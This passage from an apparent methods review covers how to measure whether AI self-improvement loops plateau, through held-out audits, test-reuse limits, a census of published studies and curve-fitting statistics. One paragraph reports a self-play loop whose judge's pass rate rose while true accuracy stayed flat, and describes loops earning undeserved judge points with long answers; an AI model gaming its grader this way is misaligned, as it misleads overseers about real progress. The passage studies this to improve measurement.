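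The paper also has a table of scores from three training seeds, with average gains of 3.25, 1.86 and 2.56 points, which don't flatten. The table begins at the same 30.15 as the main run, but its later scores are all more than 8 points lower than the main run's, and the paper doesn't label them as the seven-benchmark average, so it is unclear how to interpret them. The scores 30.15 and 43.22 also reappear as overall results in a table of development scores, which casts some doubt on how separate the outside benchmarks were. *ECG-RSI* is good evidence that a feedback set can make progress look steadier than it is, but we can't learn much from it about where this loop stops improving.

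Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, report a larger gap. Their coding agent edits its own code using records of its earlier attempts, including how other versions handled the same task. On the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided the loop, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The researchers then froze the agent and tested it on two benchmarks not used in the loop, where it gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual.

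Those gains are six and eight tasks out of 60. By Wang's rule of thumb, each is about twice its standard error, so the gains are probably real, but their size is very uncertain. An agent from an older method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, gained 27.1 points on the same Polyglot tasks, but then lost two tasks on SWE-bench Pro and gained one on SWE-bench Multilingual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs.

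The held-out gains may be smaller because the SWE-bench tasks are harder and of a different kind, rather than because the agent memorised its development tasks. When the researchers paired the evolved code with a stronger model, it solved 96.9% of all 225 Polyglot tasks, most of which had not guided the loop. A cleaner test of overfitting would use the same model before and after the run, and compare scores on development tasks with scores on unused tasks from the same benchmark.

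A development curve can also flatten too early because few unsolved tasks remain. At 93.2%, the agent had only about four of the 60 left to solve.

Luck also distorts the curve, because the loop keeps candidates that happened to score well. In one study from Chen and colleagues' census, researchers rescored 23 of the best candidates, and 19 of them had a first score above the average of their later scores. Chen and colleagues also prove that a loop whose changes never help can still show a rising development score.

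Held-out questions do not help much if their grader makes the same mistakes as the loop's own judge. Chen and colleagues describe a self-play study in which the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy against hidden answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors. In the census paper's analysis, the held-out gain is too high by λ times the growth in the judge's bias, where λ is the fraction of that bias the held-out grader shares. If the loop learns to write long answers that get 5 undeserved points from its judge, and the held-out grader shares 60% of that bias, the held-out gain is 3 points too high. When the loop can rewrite its own judge, development scores from different rounds are not on the same scale.

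### Limiting what the loop learns from its test

Buying a new set of test questions for every round of a loop is expensive. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes a procedure called REUSE, which lets a loop use one test set many times by limiting the information it gets back. In each round, the loop proposes K candidates using separate development data. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on the test set and returns only its decision, either to promote a specific candidate or to reject them all. The loop receives no scores or results on individual questions.

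To compare a candidate with the current system, REUSE counts the questions on which only one of them succeeds. If the candidate were no better, it would win each of these with a probability of at most one half. REUSE promotes the candidate only if its number of wins would be sufficiently unlikely under that assumption.

The threshold for "sufficiently unlikely" has to allow for the information in the decisions themselves, because later candidates depend on them. After t − 1 rounds with p promotions, there are C(t − 1, p) × K^p possible histories, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which the promotions occurred. REUSE divides its total error allowance α among all of them, so that each comparison receives

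δ = α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)].

If the test set is a fresh sample and the loop receives only decisions, then with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

With α at 5%, eight candidates per round and half of δ going to this comparison (the rest supports a lower bound on the size of the gain), a candidate in round 1 has to win 18 of the 20 questions if the results differ on 20. An ordinary test at the 5% level would require 15. In round 10, after three promotions, a candidate has to win 82 of 100 such questions, compared with 59 in an ordinary test.

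The paper tests the procedure on predicting the type of forest cover on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the paper used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether promotions were real improvements. With a reused test of 2,000 examples, a simple rule that promoted the best candidate whenever it beat the current system made 75 false promotions in 30 runs, or 19% of its promotions. The worst rule reached 20.7%. None of REUSE's roughly 96 promotions were false. The reused test overstated the final gain by 0.43 points under the simple rule and by 0.05 under REUSE.

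False promotions did little harm to the final system, whose true gain was 7.04 points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. False promotions matter more to someone studying the curve, because about a fifth of the simple rule's apparent improvements were not real. A cruder correction, which divided the error allowance equally among all possible comparisons, also made no false promotions but gained only 2.35 points.

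REUSE can itself cause a plateau. The smallest gain it can reliably detect is about √(2d ln(2/δ)/n), which grows as δ shrinks. With n = 2,000 questions and d = 10% of results changing, this is 2.7 points in round 1 and 4.9 in round 10 after three promotions. A run could therefore stop promoting changes while its candidates still offered gains of 2 or 3 points. With 500 questions, the threshold is already 5.3 points in round 1, so the procedure suits loops with large, fast tests much better than agents that take an hour over each task.

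### How often studies take these measurements

Chen and colleagues searched a preprint server for papers whose title or abstract mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant, up to 17 October 2026. Of 173 papers, 114 ran and evaluated a loop, and 90 described their own loop as recursive self-improvement. They recorded whether each study reports an audit, meaning an evaluation independent of the loop's own choices.

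| Reported in the study | 90 studies | Human-checked sample of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
| Audit across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| Baseline with a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| Audits of two or more reruns | 22% | 14% |

Of the 90 studies, 73% report only one run or do not say how many they did. Only 10 give both development and audited scores for the same rounds, which readers need to spot a case like *ECG-RSI*. Six combine an audit across rounds, audited reruns and a baseline with a matched budget.

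The right-hand column is there because an AI assistant did the initial coding. A human independently coded a random sample, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the human in 174. The full census therefore probably overstates how often studies use held-out evaluation. The sample includes some papers that don't apply the label to their own loop, but among the 22 that do, the figures are similar, at 45% for unused tasks and 14% for audited reruns. With so few studies, the interval around that 14% runs from 5% to 31%, so the sample doesn't rule out the census figure of 22%.

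The search also missed any work on self-improvement that doesn't use the phrase. In a separate set of 20 established studies, nearly all from outside the search, 25% audited reruns and 30% audited across rounds. The census covers only what papers report, and some researchers may have run checks they left out.

### A minimum measurement protocol

For a run that has to distinguish a plateau from slow growth, the least that researchers should do is as follows.

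1. **Set aside a held-out test before round 1.** Nobody should use it to choose changes, checkpoints or settings, or to decide when to stop. Its grader should be an executable check, a set of known answers, or a judge that people have validated on the loop's later outputs.
2. **Match the test to the margin.** To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point gain when the true gain is zero, the standard error of the gain has to be about 0.8 points. Under the assumptions in the table of standard errors above, this takes 500 questions with ten answers each, or nearly 4,000 questions with one.
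3. **Save the version from every round and score them all together.** Use the same questions, grader and settings, keep the result for each question, and group related questions when calculating the error.
4. **Plot the development and held-out scores for the same rounds.** Put error bars on the held-out gains, and base any claim about a plateau on the held-out curve.
5. **Rerun the whole loop at least three times from the same start.** Show every curve, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between reruns. If the budget allows only one run, limit the claim to that run.
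6. **Report what happened along the way.** As Chen and colleagues recommend, this includes the number of candidates, the number of seeds, the total cost, any change to the evaluator and any repair that a person made.

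## Fitting bounded and unbounded curves to the same few points

Researchers often fit a curve to a run's scores and read the ceiling off the curve. Kwan and colleagues' longest run with SCOPE shows how unreliable such a ceiling can be, because several curves fit its scores well.

In each round of SCOPE, one copy of a language model, the Challenger, learns to write tasks based on Wikipedia articles. Its reward is highest when the current Solver, a second copy, gets about half marks. The Solver then trains on the new tasks, which it has to answer by searching, without seeing the source article. A third copy, which stays fixed, writes the marking criteria and grades the answers. After each round, a separate model grades the latest Solver on eight outside benchmarks.

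The average score of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 in six rounds. Kwan and colleagues conclude that updating the Challenger makes self-improvement sustainable. When they froze the Challenger after round 1, the average rose by only 0.8 points over the next two rounds, compared with 3.4 when they kept updating it. This is good evidence that updating the Challenger helps during the first three rounds, but it provides little evidence about what happens after the sixth.

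The table compares the measured scores with four curves, each starting at 37.7 and fitted to rounds 1 to 6 by least squares. The last curve rises in a straight line and then stays flat.

| | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 | | |
| Logarithmic | 40.3 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 50.5 |
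| Hyperbola | 40.1 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 46.8 | 48.4 |
| Saturating exponential | 40.1 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 45.8 | 46.0 |
| Straight rise, then flat | 39.6 | 41.5 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

The logarithmic curve has b = 3.73. The hyperbola has A = 12.1 and h = 4.0, giving a ceiling of 49.8, and the exponential has A = 8.3 and k = 0.34, giving a ceiling of 46.0. The fourth curve gains 1.9 points a round until halfway through round 4. All four curves stay within 0.6 points of every score. Letting the starting score vary makes little difference, with b rising to 3.84 and the exponential's ceiling falling to 45.9.

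If a run counts as saturated when it will gain less than 2 points over the next six rounds, then this run has saturated if it follows the exponential (a gain of 0.9 points) or the hyperbola (1.8), but not if it follows the logarithmic curve (2.3).

### Flattening per round, nearly steady per doubling

The gains in successive rounds were 2.0, 2.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 points, which looks like a loop running out of improvements. The gains from doubling the number of rounds look much steadier:

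| | Rounds 1 to 2 | Rounds 2 to 4 | Rounds 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Logarithmic | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Hyperbola | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Saturating exponential | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The top row is weak evidence against the logarithmic curve. The measured gains decrease, while the gains on the fitted logarithmic curve, shown in the second row, increase. The evidence is weak because a low round 1 score, which all three smooth curves overestimate, inflated the first gain of 2.2.

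### Are the late gains just noise?

If the run stopped improving in round 4, the last three scores, 43.9, 44.4 and 44.8, are only noise around 44.4. The individual benchmark scores make this unlikely. Between rounds 4 and 6, all eight rose, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of eight rises would be 1 in 256. The average rise was 0.95 points, with a standard error of 0.16 based on the spread across benchmarks. The gain in round 6 alone was 0.40, with a standard error of 0.13.

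These errors imply that each average score is accurate to about 0.1 points. That is surprisingly precise, since Kwan and colleagues limited each benchmark to 1,000 tasks and sampled both the model's answers and the grades at random. If the estimate is right, the exponential's miss of 0.37 points in round 1 is too large to be measurement error. In that case, either none of the smooth curves is correct, or some rounds of training go better than others. A lucky training job could also raise all eight benchmarks together, so only reruns can show whether the loop usually improves in rounds 5 and 6.

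The scores scatter around the three smooth curves by 0.2 to 0.3 points, after adjusting for the number of parameters. The calculations below assume that each score has a total error of 0.3 points, independent from round to round. This assumption favors the logarithmic curve, because 0.3 points is the scatter around that curve.

### Why curves with different ceilings agree

Over a few rounds, all that a smooth curve has to match is the level of the scores, the gain per round and the rate at which that gain is shrinking. Let s be the gain per round at some point in the run, and c the amount by which it shrinks each round. The distance still to climb from that point is

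- s²/c on the exponential,
- 2s²/c on the hyperbola, and
- unlimited on a logarithmic curve with an adjustable time scale, b ln(1 + t/τ), where τ sets how many rounds it takes to slow down.

All three curves can have the same level, s, and c at a given point, so they are almost identical near it. They differ at first only in how quickly the slowing fades, which is hard to see in six scores.

The scores also give only a rough estimate of c. From rounds 2 to 4, s is (43.9 − 41.9)/2 = 1.0 and c is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The exponential's ceiling is then 43.1 + 2.5 = 45.6, and the hyperbola's is 48.1. If the round 3 score were 43.0 instead of 43.1, c would be 0.2 and the exponential's ceiling would be 48.0. If the score were 43.2, that ceiling would be 44.9. So changing one score by a tenth of a point can move the estimated ceiling by more than two points. Fitting all six scores makes the estimate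 steadier, but only if the exponential is the right curve.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in forecasts based on S-shaped curves. Early data are very informative about how fast something is growing but provide very little information about where it will stop. After the midpoint, the data become informative about the ceiling and less so about the initial growth rate. *SCOPE*'s gains were already shrinking by round 3, so its scores are more informative about a ceiling than data from the start of an S-curve would be.

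Even so, this information depends on the assumed curve. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that are identical until they reach half their ceiling, so no one could tell them apart, even with unlimited, error-free data from before that point. A loop could also follow a logarithmic curve exactly until round 10 and then stop improving, with no sign of this in its first six rounds. In such cases, they write, fitting a curve with a well-defined ceiling gives only "spurious certainty".

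### Testing other ceilings with the profile likelihood

A parameter is non-identifiable if the data can't determine its value. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two forms. In structural non-identifiability, changes in other parameters can completely cancel a change in this one, so more measurements of the same kind will never help. In practical non-identifiability, the confidence interval is infinite on at least one side, but enough further data would make it finite.

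The profile likelihood shows whether a ceiling is practically identifiable. We fix the ceiling at each of several values, refit all the other parameters, and record how well the curve fits. The data determine the ceiling only if the fit worsens quickly on both sides of the best value.

To avoid assuming a particular shape, we can use a flexible curve that includes the others as special cases:

S = S0 + A(1 − (1 + t/τ)^(−p)).

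When p = 1, this is the hyperbola. As p grows, with τ growing in proportion, it approaches the exponential. As p shrinks towards zero and A grows to compensate, it approaches the logarithmic curve with an adjustable time scale. These are the sums of squared misses for *SCOPE*:

| Ceiling fixed at | Saturating exponential | Hyperbola | Flexible curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.54 | 3.94 | 0.54 |
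| 46 | 0.19 | 2.04 | 0.19 |
| 47 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 0.23 |
| 48 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 3.36 | 1.72 | 0.37 |
| No ceiling | 5.90 | 5.90 | 0.43 |

The 95% interval contains every ceiling for which

RSS(ceiling) ≤ RSS(best) + 3.84σ²,

where RSS is the sum of squared misses, σ is the error in each score, and 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With σ = 0.3, the allowance is 0.35. The interval then runs from 45.0 to 47.5 for the exponential and from 47.7 to 53.1 for the hyperbola.

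These intervals don't overlap, although both curves fit the scores well. Each interval is valid only if its curve is correct, so a researcher who fit only one curve would be overconfident about the ceiling.

For the flexible curve, the best sum is 0.19, so the limit is 0.53. The interval for the ceiling starts at about 45.0 and has no upper end, because even a curve with no ceiling has a sum of 0.43, which is below the limit. Under these assumptions, *SCOPE*'s ceiling is practically non-identifiable.

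This result depends on the size of the error, σ. With σ = 0.2, the interval would run from about 45.3 to about 54. When σ is greater than about 0.25, the interval has no upper limit, so claiming a ceiling requires measuring the error well.

Many fitting programs report a simpler interval, the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. They calculate that error from how sharply the fit worsens right next to the best estimate. Wieland and colleagues show that this method can give a finite interval for a parameter that the data don't determine. The interval is also always symmetrical, whereas the hyperbola's profile interval extends 2.1 points below the best estimate and 3.3 points above it.

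Larger studies have the same difficulty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, study scaling laws, which predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. In a simulated example, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the best possible. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute in the data, their predictions of the compute needed for a given performance differed by a factor of 75. On four real datasets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's result gave predictions that differed by factors of 14 to 146. They recommend reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits.

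### What R², AIC and AICc can tell us

R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a curve accounts for. It is 0.974 for the logarithmic curve, 0.984 for the hyperbola, 0.990 for the exponential and 0.963 for the straight rise followed by a flat line. If we include the starting score, which every curve matches by design, all four values rise to between 0.984 and 0.996. Cheng and colleagues also found that a bounded and an unbounded curve both fitted the scores from their training runs well. We therefore can't tell much about the shape of the curve from a high R².

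In *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, Spiess and Neumeyer (2010) simulated thousands of datasets from a known S-shaped curve, fitted nine different curves to each, and counted how often each measure of fit selected the right one. When the noise was low or moderate, R² adjusted for the number of parameters selected the right curve less than half the time, while AICc did so more than 80% of the time.

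AIC, the Akaike information criterion, rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. AICc adds a correction for small samples. For least-squares fits they are

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1),

where n is the number of scores and k the number of estimated parameters. Lower values are better, but only the differences between curves matter. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* repeats a common rule of thumb that researchers should use AICc whenever n/k is below 40, which would include every run discussed here.

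The size of the errors is itself an estimated parameter, so k should be 2 for the logarithmic curve and 3 for the exponential. With n = 6, the sums are:

| | Logarithmic | Saturating exponential |
|---|---|---|
| n ln(RSS/n) | −15.3 | −20.8 |
| 2k | 4 | 6 |
| AIC | −11.3 | −14.8 |
| Small-sample correction | 4 | 12 |
| AICc | −7.3 | −2.8 |

AIC favours the exponential by 3.5, but AICc favours the logarithmic curve by 4.5. The exponential's better fit counts 5.5 in its favour, and AIC's parameter penalty counts 2 against it. AICc's small-sample correction counts another 8 against it, and would do so for any six scores. For a log-sigmoid with a fixed start, k is 4 and the correction is 40, so the log-sigmoid would need an almost perfect fit to win.

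Researchers do not always count the error variance as a parameter in k. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, for example, uses k = 2 for a straight line, counting only the slope and intercept. If we do the same here, the corrections fall to 1 and 4, and the exponential has the lower AICc by 0.5. Which curve wins therefore depends on whether k includes the error variance, and many papers don't mention this choice.

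As a rule of thumb, *The Rules of Human T Cell Fate in vivo* treats a difference of less than 2 as too small to support the winner, 6 as sufficient, and more than 10 as favouring it with confidence. The differences of 3.5 and 4.5 are both below 6. *Unified tumor growth mechanisms from multimodel inference and dataset integration* also points out that the AICc formula comes from linear regression with normally distributed errors, but the exponential and the hyperbola are not linear in their parameters, and six scores are too few to check how the errors are distributed.

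Measuring the error separately, from reruns and repeated scoring, is better than estimating it from six residuals. When the error's standard deviation σ is known, AIC becomes RSS/σ² + 2k, where k no longer counts σ as a parameter, and the small-sample correction is unnecessary. The table shows how far each curve's AIC is above that of the best curve.

| | AIC | AICc, error counted in k | AICc, error not counted | AIC with σ known to be 0.3 |
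|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Hyperbola | 2.8 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Saturating exponential | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight rise, then flat | 7.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.3 |

With σ = 0.3, the three smooth curves are too close to tell apart. If σ were known to be 0.15, the exponential would fit better than the logarithmic curve by 10.5. Better measurements can therefore distinguish the curves without more rounds.

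More data would also help, but perhaps less than hoped. In Spiess and Neumeyer's noisiest simulations, AICc selected the right curve only 49% of the time, even with 26 points per dataset. The noise was about 4% of the data's range, similar to an error of 0.3 points in a run that gained 7.1.

Researchers can check whether a selection method works for their own run, as *The Rules of Human T Cell Fate in vivo* does for its models. They generate artificial runs from each fitted curve, with the same number of rounds and realistic noise, and apply the method to each. If the method often picks the exponential curve for runs generated from the logarithmic one, its result on the real run is weak evidence.

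### Choosing which curves to fit

Theory does not narrow the choice much. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner that must encounter each kind of situation to master it. If there are K equally common kinds, the share it has not mastered after D examples falls exponentially, as e^(−D/K). If some kinds are common and many are rare, the share falls as a power law, because the rare ones take longer to turn up. A self-improvement loop could plausibly follow either curve, depending on its tasks. A model based on the gap between solving problems and checking solutions also predicts an exponential.

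Evidence from ordinary machine learning is also mixed. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reviews studies of how performance changes with the amount of training data. Power laws with a limit often fit well, but exponentials did better on some problems, and the largest study in the review found that power laws were not necessarily better than the alternatives. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the curve that best fits a set of points does not always best predict later points.

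Averaging can also change a curve's shape. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) mentions a suggestion that some observed power laws may be artefacts of averaging individuals who each follow an exponential. If some improve quickly and others slowly, their average rises fast at first and then keeps rising slowly for a long time. *SCOPE*'s score averages eight benchmarks that improved at different speeds. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, 7.8 of the 16.8 points gained came in round 1, compared with 1.0 of 5.9 on SQA-CS-V2, another such test. The average could therefore keep rising for longer than a single exponential would suggest, even if every benchmark has a ceiling.

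A reasonable minimum is to fit a logarithmic curve, an exponential, a hyperbola and a curve that goes flat after some round. Researchers should choose the list before seeing the scores, and plot every curve that fits acceptably out to the last round their claim covers. If all of these curves predict a gain below the margin, the choice of curve doesn't matter for that claim. The choice does matter for *SCOPE*, because the curves disagree on whether the gain over the next six rounds will stay below the margin of 2 points.

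### Leaving out scores

All three smooth curves have their largest error at *SCOPE*'s round 1 score. A researcher could leave that round out, arguing that the Solver was still learning to use the search tool. Refitting the exponential to rounds 2 to 6 brings it within 0.03 points of every remaining score and lowers its ceiling to 45.6. Its AIC advantage over the logarithmic curve increases from 3.5 to 19.

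The new fit matches the published scores more closely than their precision justifies, since they are rounded to the nearest 0.1. Omitting one score has made an undecided comparison look like overwhelming evidence for a ceiling.

Excluding early data can be justified. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours of training, about one pass through the training questions, because these early scores often follow a different pattern. The paper states this rule and tests whether it affects the fit. For its longest run, fitting the log-sigmoid to data up to 50,000 GPU hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the fit started at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 hours. Fitting from 0 to 100,000 hours gave 0.655.

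The power law towards a limit was much more sensitive to where the fit started. Its fitted ceiling was 1.0 when the fit started at 1,500 GPU hours and 0.74 when it started at 5,000, while the actual scores levelled off near 0.65. A self-improvement run with six rounds has too few points to discard the early ones. Researchers should decide before the run on any rule for excluding rounds, and should report the fits both with and without the excluded rounds.

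### Fitting reruns and reporting the fit

Luck in one round carries over to later ones. The intervals above don't account for this, so they are probably too narrow. Fitting each rerun separately measures the uncertainty more directly, because each run's fitted ceiling or growth rate then includes the effect of all the luck in that run.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* fitted curves to three independent training runs. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 either way, or 1.5 points out of 100, and the paper treats differences of less than 0.02 between methods as within the margin of error. Those runs had far more evaluations than a typical self-improvement run has rounds, so ceilings fitted to six-round runs will probably vary more.

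*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) uses data closer in size to a self-improvement run. For each combination of dataset and model, it fits a three-parameter power law to seven points from each of 11 to 30 independent replicators. It reports how much the fitted exponent varies between replicators, and also fits one curve to all of their points together. The combined fit is useful for estimating the typical curve, and the variation shows how far a fit to a single run can be from it.

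That paper also limits each parameter to a plausible range. It flags but keeps fits that reach certain limits, such as the maximum exponent. A fitted ceiling should be treated the same way. If the program can't search above 60 and returns a ceiling of 60, that value reflects the search limit rather than a property of the loop.

The fitting program can fail to find the best parameters even when the curve is suitable. It usually starts from a guess and improves it step by step, so it may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that a standard method with 3,125 starting points ended with fitting errors 2% to 180% above the minimum on their four real datasets. Their alternative divides the possible parameter values into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any curve in each box could have, and discards the boxes that can't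 contain the best fit. For a curve with only two parameters, trying every combination on a fine grid is usually enough.

Another common shortcut is taking logarithms to turn a curve into a straight line. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, advise against it because it changes the distribution of the errors and exaggerates those at small values. Suppose we fit the logarithm of *SCOPE*'s distance from an assumed ceiling of 45. An error of 0.1 in the last score would change that distance from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3, and affect the fit far more than the same error in round 1.

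Papers often omit the details needed to check a fit. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, some of which used as few as four points per fit. Only 28 described how they fitted their curves, only 19 provided analysis code, and most reported no meaningful validation. Li and colleagues also varied the fitting choices, including the formula, the starting values and which models to include, and found that each choice affected the result.

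A self-improvement run is small enough to report in full. A single table can hold the scores from every round and rerun, their errors, the curves the researchers tried, the limits on the parameters and the interval for each ceiling. With that table, anyone who doubts the choice of curve can repeat the fits in a few minutes.

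## Deciding how many rounds to run

A logarithmic curve, a hyperbola and an exponential fit Kwan and colleagues' six rounds about equally well, but their predictions diverge more and more in later rounds. A researcher can treat such a run as a pilot and calculate how long a second run would have to be for the differences between the predictions to be distinguishable from noise.

### The basic calculation

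1. Fit the rival curves to the pilot.
2. Predict the score at a possible last round, T, from each curve. The difference between the predictions is the gap, g.
3. Require the gap to be at least 2.8 standard errors.
4. Convert that standard error into a number of test questions, n = p(1 − p)(2.8/g)², where p is the expected score and both p and g are fractions.

Skeptric's *Statistical Testing* explains that the figure of 2.8 is 1.96 + 0.84. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and a true effect 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold has an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

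The table shows the results of applying these steps to the pilot, assuming each score is the share of questions answered correctly, with one answer per question. The gap is between the logarithmic and exponential curves.

| Last round | Gap in points | Standard error needed | Questions needed | Questions needed against the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 2,500,000 | Out of reach |
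| 8 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 80,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 9,200 | 78,000 |
| 20 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 900 | 4,200 |

Running eight rounds instead of six reduces the number of test questions needed to detect a ceiling about thirtyfold. For a run of this kind, stopping at six rounds and using a bigger test is a very poor way to look for one.

The table is only as reliable as the pilot's estimates. The exponential fit gave a 95% interval of 45.0 to 47.5 for the ceiling. With a ceiling of 45.0, the gap at round 12 would be 2.3 points and 3,600 questions would be enough. With a ceiling of 47.5, the gap would be 0.3 points and the test would need over 200,000 questions. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) reports that formal methods for planning such comparisons are also sensitive to the parameters assumed for one of the curves. Planning for the small gap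 is safer.

### Why the requirement is really higher

The calculation assumes that the exponential keeps the ceiling it had after the pilot. But if the score at round 12 came in above the prediction, anyone who believed in a ceiling could refit the curve and get a higher one. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, study a criterion that allows for this. It uses the smallest disagreement that remains after the rival curve has had its parameters readjusted:

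Δ = the minimum, over all A and k, of the sum over rounds of (logarithmic score − exponential score)².

With an error of σ in each score, the requirement becomes √Δ ≥ 2.8σ.

The next table compares an exponential curve fixed after the pilot with one refitted to the whole run. The comparison assumes that the true scores follow the pilot's logarithmic curve exactly, that the researcher tests every round, that the starting score is known, and that errors are independent from round to round.

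| Last round | Ceiling after refitting | Gap at the last round, before and after refitting | Questions per round, fixed exponential | Questions per round, refitted exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45.8 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 240,000 | 250,000 |
| 12 | 47.5 | 1.5 and 0.3 | 3,600 | 28,000 |
| 20 | 48.9 | 3.1 and 0.5 | 360 | 7,300 |

Refitting makes little difference at round 6, because the pilot had already fitted both curves there. It raises the number of questions needed per round eightfold at round 12 and twentyfold at round 20, because the exponential's ceiling rises as the run gets longer, which keeps the curve close to the scores. Ruling out a refitted hyperbola is even harder and takes about 30,000 questions per round at round 20.

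No run is long enough to rule out every ceiling, because Δ is effectively zero for the flexible curve from the previous section. A plan therefore has to specify which bounded curves the run is meant to rule out.

Variation between reruns, which a bigger test can't reduce, raises the requirement further. If its standard deviation is 1 point, the gap in a single run must be at least 2.8 points. The pilot's fixed curves reach that gap at round 19.

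### Counting in doublings and spacing the audits

Once the exponential is nearly flat, the gap grows only as fast as the logarithmic curve. It widens by b ln 2, or 2.6 points, each time 1 + t doubles, reaching 2.1 points at round 15, 4.7 at round 31 and 7.3 at round 63. Five more rounds almost double 1 + t after round 5, but after round 50 they add only 0.35 points to the gap. It is therefore more useful to measure a run's length in doublings of 1 + t than in rounds. A seven-round run is three doublings long.

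The same reasoning applies to choosing which rounds to audit on the held-out test. Here are four schedules for a 20-round run, again assuming a logarithmic truth and a refitted exponential:

| Rounds audited | Questions per audit | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 | Tens of millions | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 42,000 | 210,000 |
| Every round from 1 to 20 | 7,300 | 146,000 |
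| 1, 3, 6, 11, 20 | 18,000 | 88,000 |

Five audits spaced roughly geometrically do better than five evenly spaced ones, and use fewer answers than auditing all twenty rounds. Auditing only the last five rounds is nearly useless, because an exponential can match both the level and the slope of a logarithmic curve over a short stretch. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) similarly expect a few well-separated sizes to be far more informative than many nearby ones when predicting large language models from small ones.

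Statistical theory also puts the informative rounds early. *Saturated locally optimal designs under differentiable optimality criteria* (Hu, Yang and Stufken, 2015) shows how to find the best measurement points for a wide class of curves, which often need no more points than they have parameters. *On the de la Garza Phenomenon* (2009) proves that three points, including both ends of the range, are enough for the hyperbola and for a logarithmic curve with an adjustable time scale. If we apply the usual criterion, which minimizes the joint uncertainty in the parameters, the middle point of a 20-round run is round 3 for the pilot's hyperbola and round 2 for its logarithmic curve.

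Three audits are too few to distinguish saturation from slow growth, because a curve with three parameters can usually pass through all three points. They would give precise estimates if the form of the curve were already known, but they can't test whether that form is right. Auditing rounds 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on includes both the first and last rounds and provides extra points for choosing between curves.

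Some audits need more questions than others because their errors move the prediction more. Lourie and colleagues calculate how far an error in one measurement moves a straight-line prediction. A logarithmic curve is a straight line when plotted against ln(1 + t), so their formula applies to it. For audits at rounds 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 and a prediction for round 31, the weights are −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. An error of 1 point at round 15 shifts the prediction by 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 points for the same error at round 1.

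If prediction were the only aim, the researcher would divide the questions in proportion to the size of these weights, so 10,000 answers would split into 2,000, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 4,000. That leaves very few answers at round 1 for checking the shape of the curve, so a compromise between this split and an equal one is more sensible.

The researcher has to run the rounds in order but can audit saved versions at any time, so earlier audit results can guide the choice of later audits. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) chooses training runs one at a time, based on how much each is expected to improve a prediction relative to its cost. After auditing the first and last rounds, the researcher could choose which middle rounds to audit in the same way. The plan should include the rule for this choice, since picking rounds by their development scores would reintroduce selection bias.

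### Dividing a fixed budget

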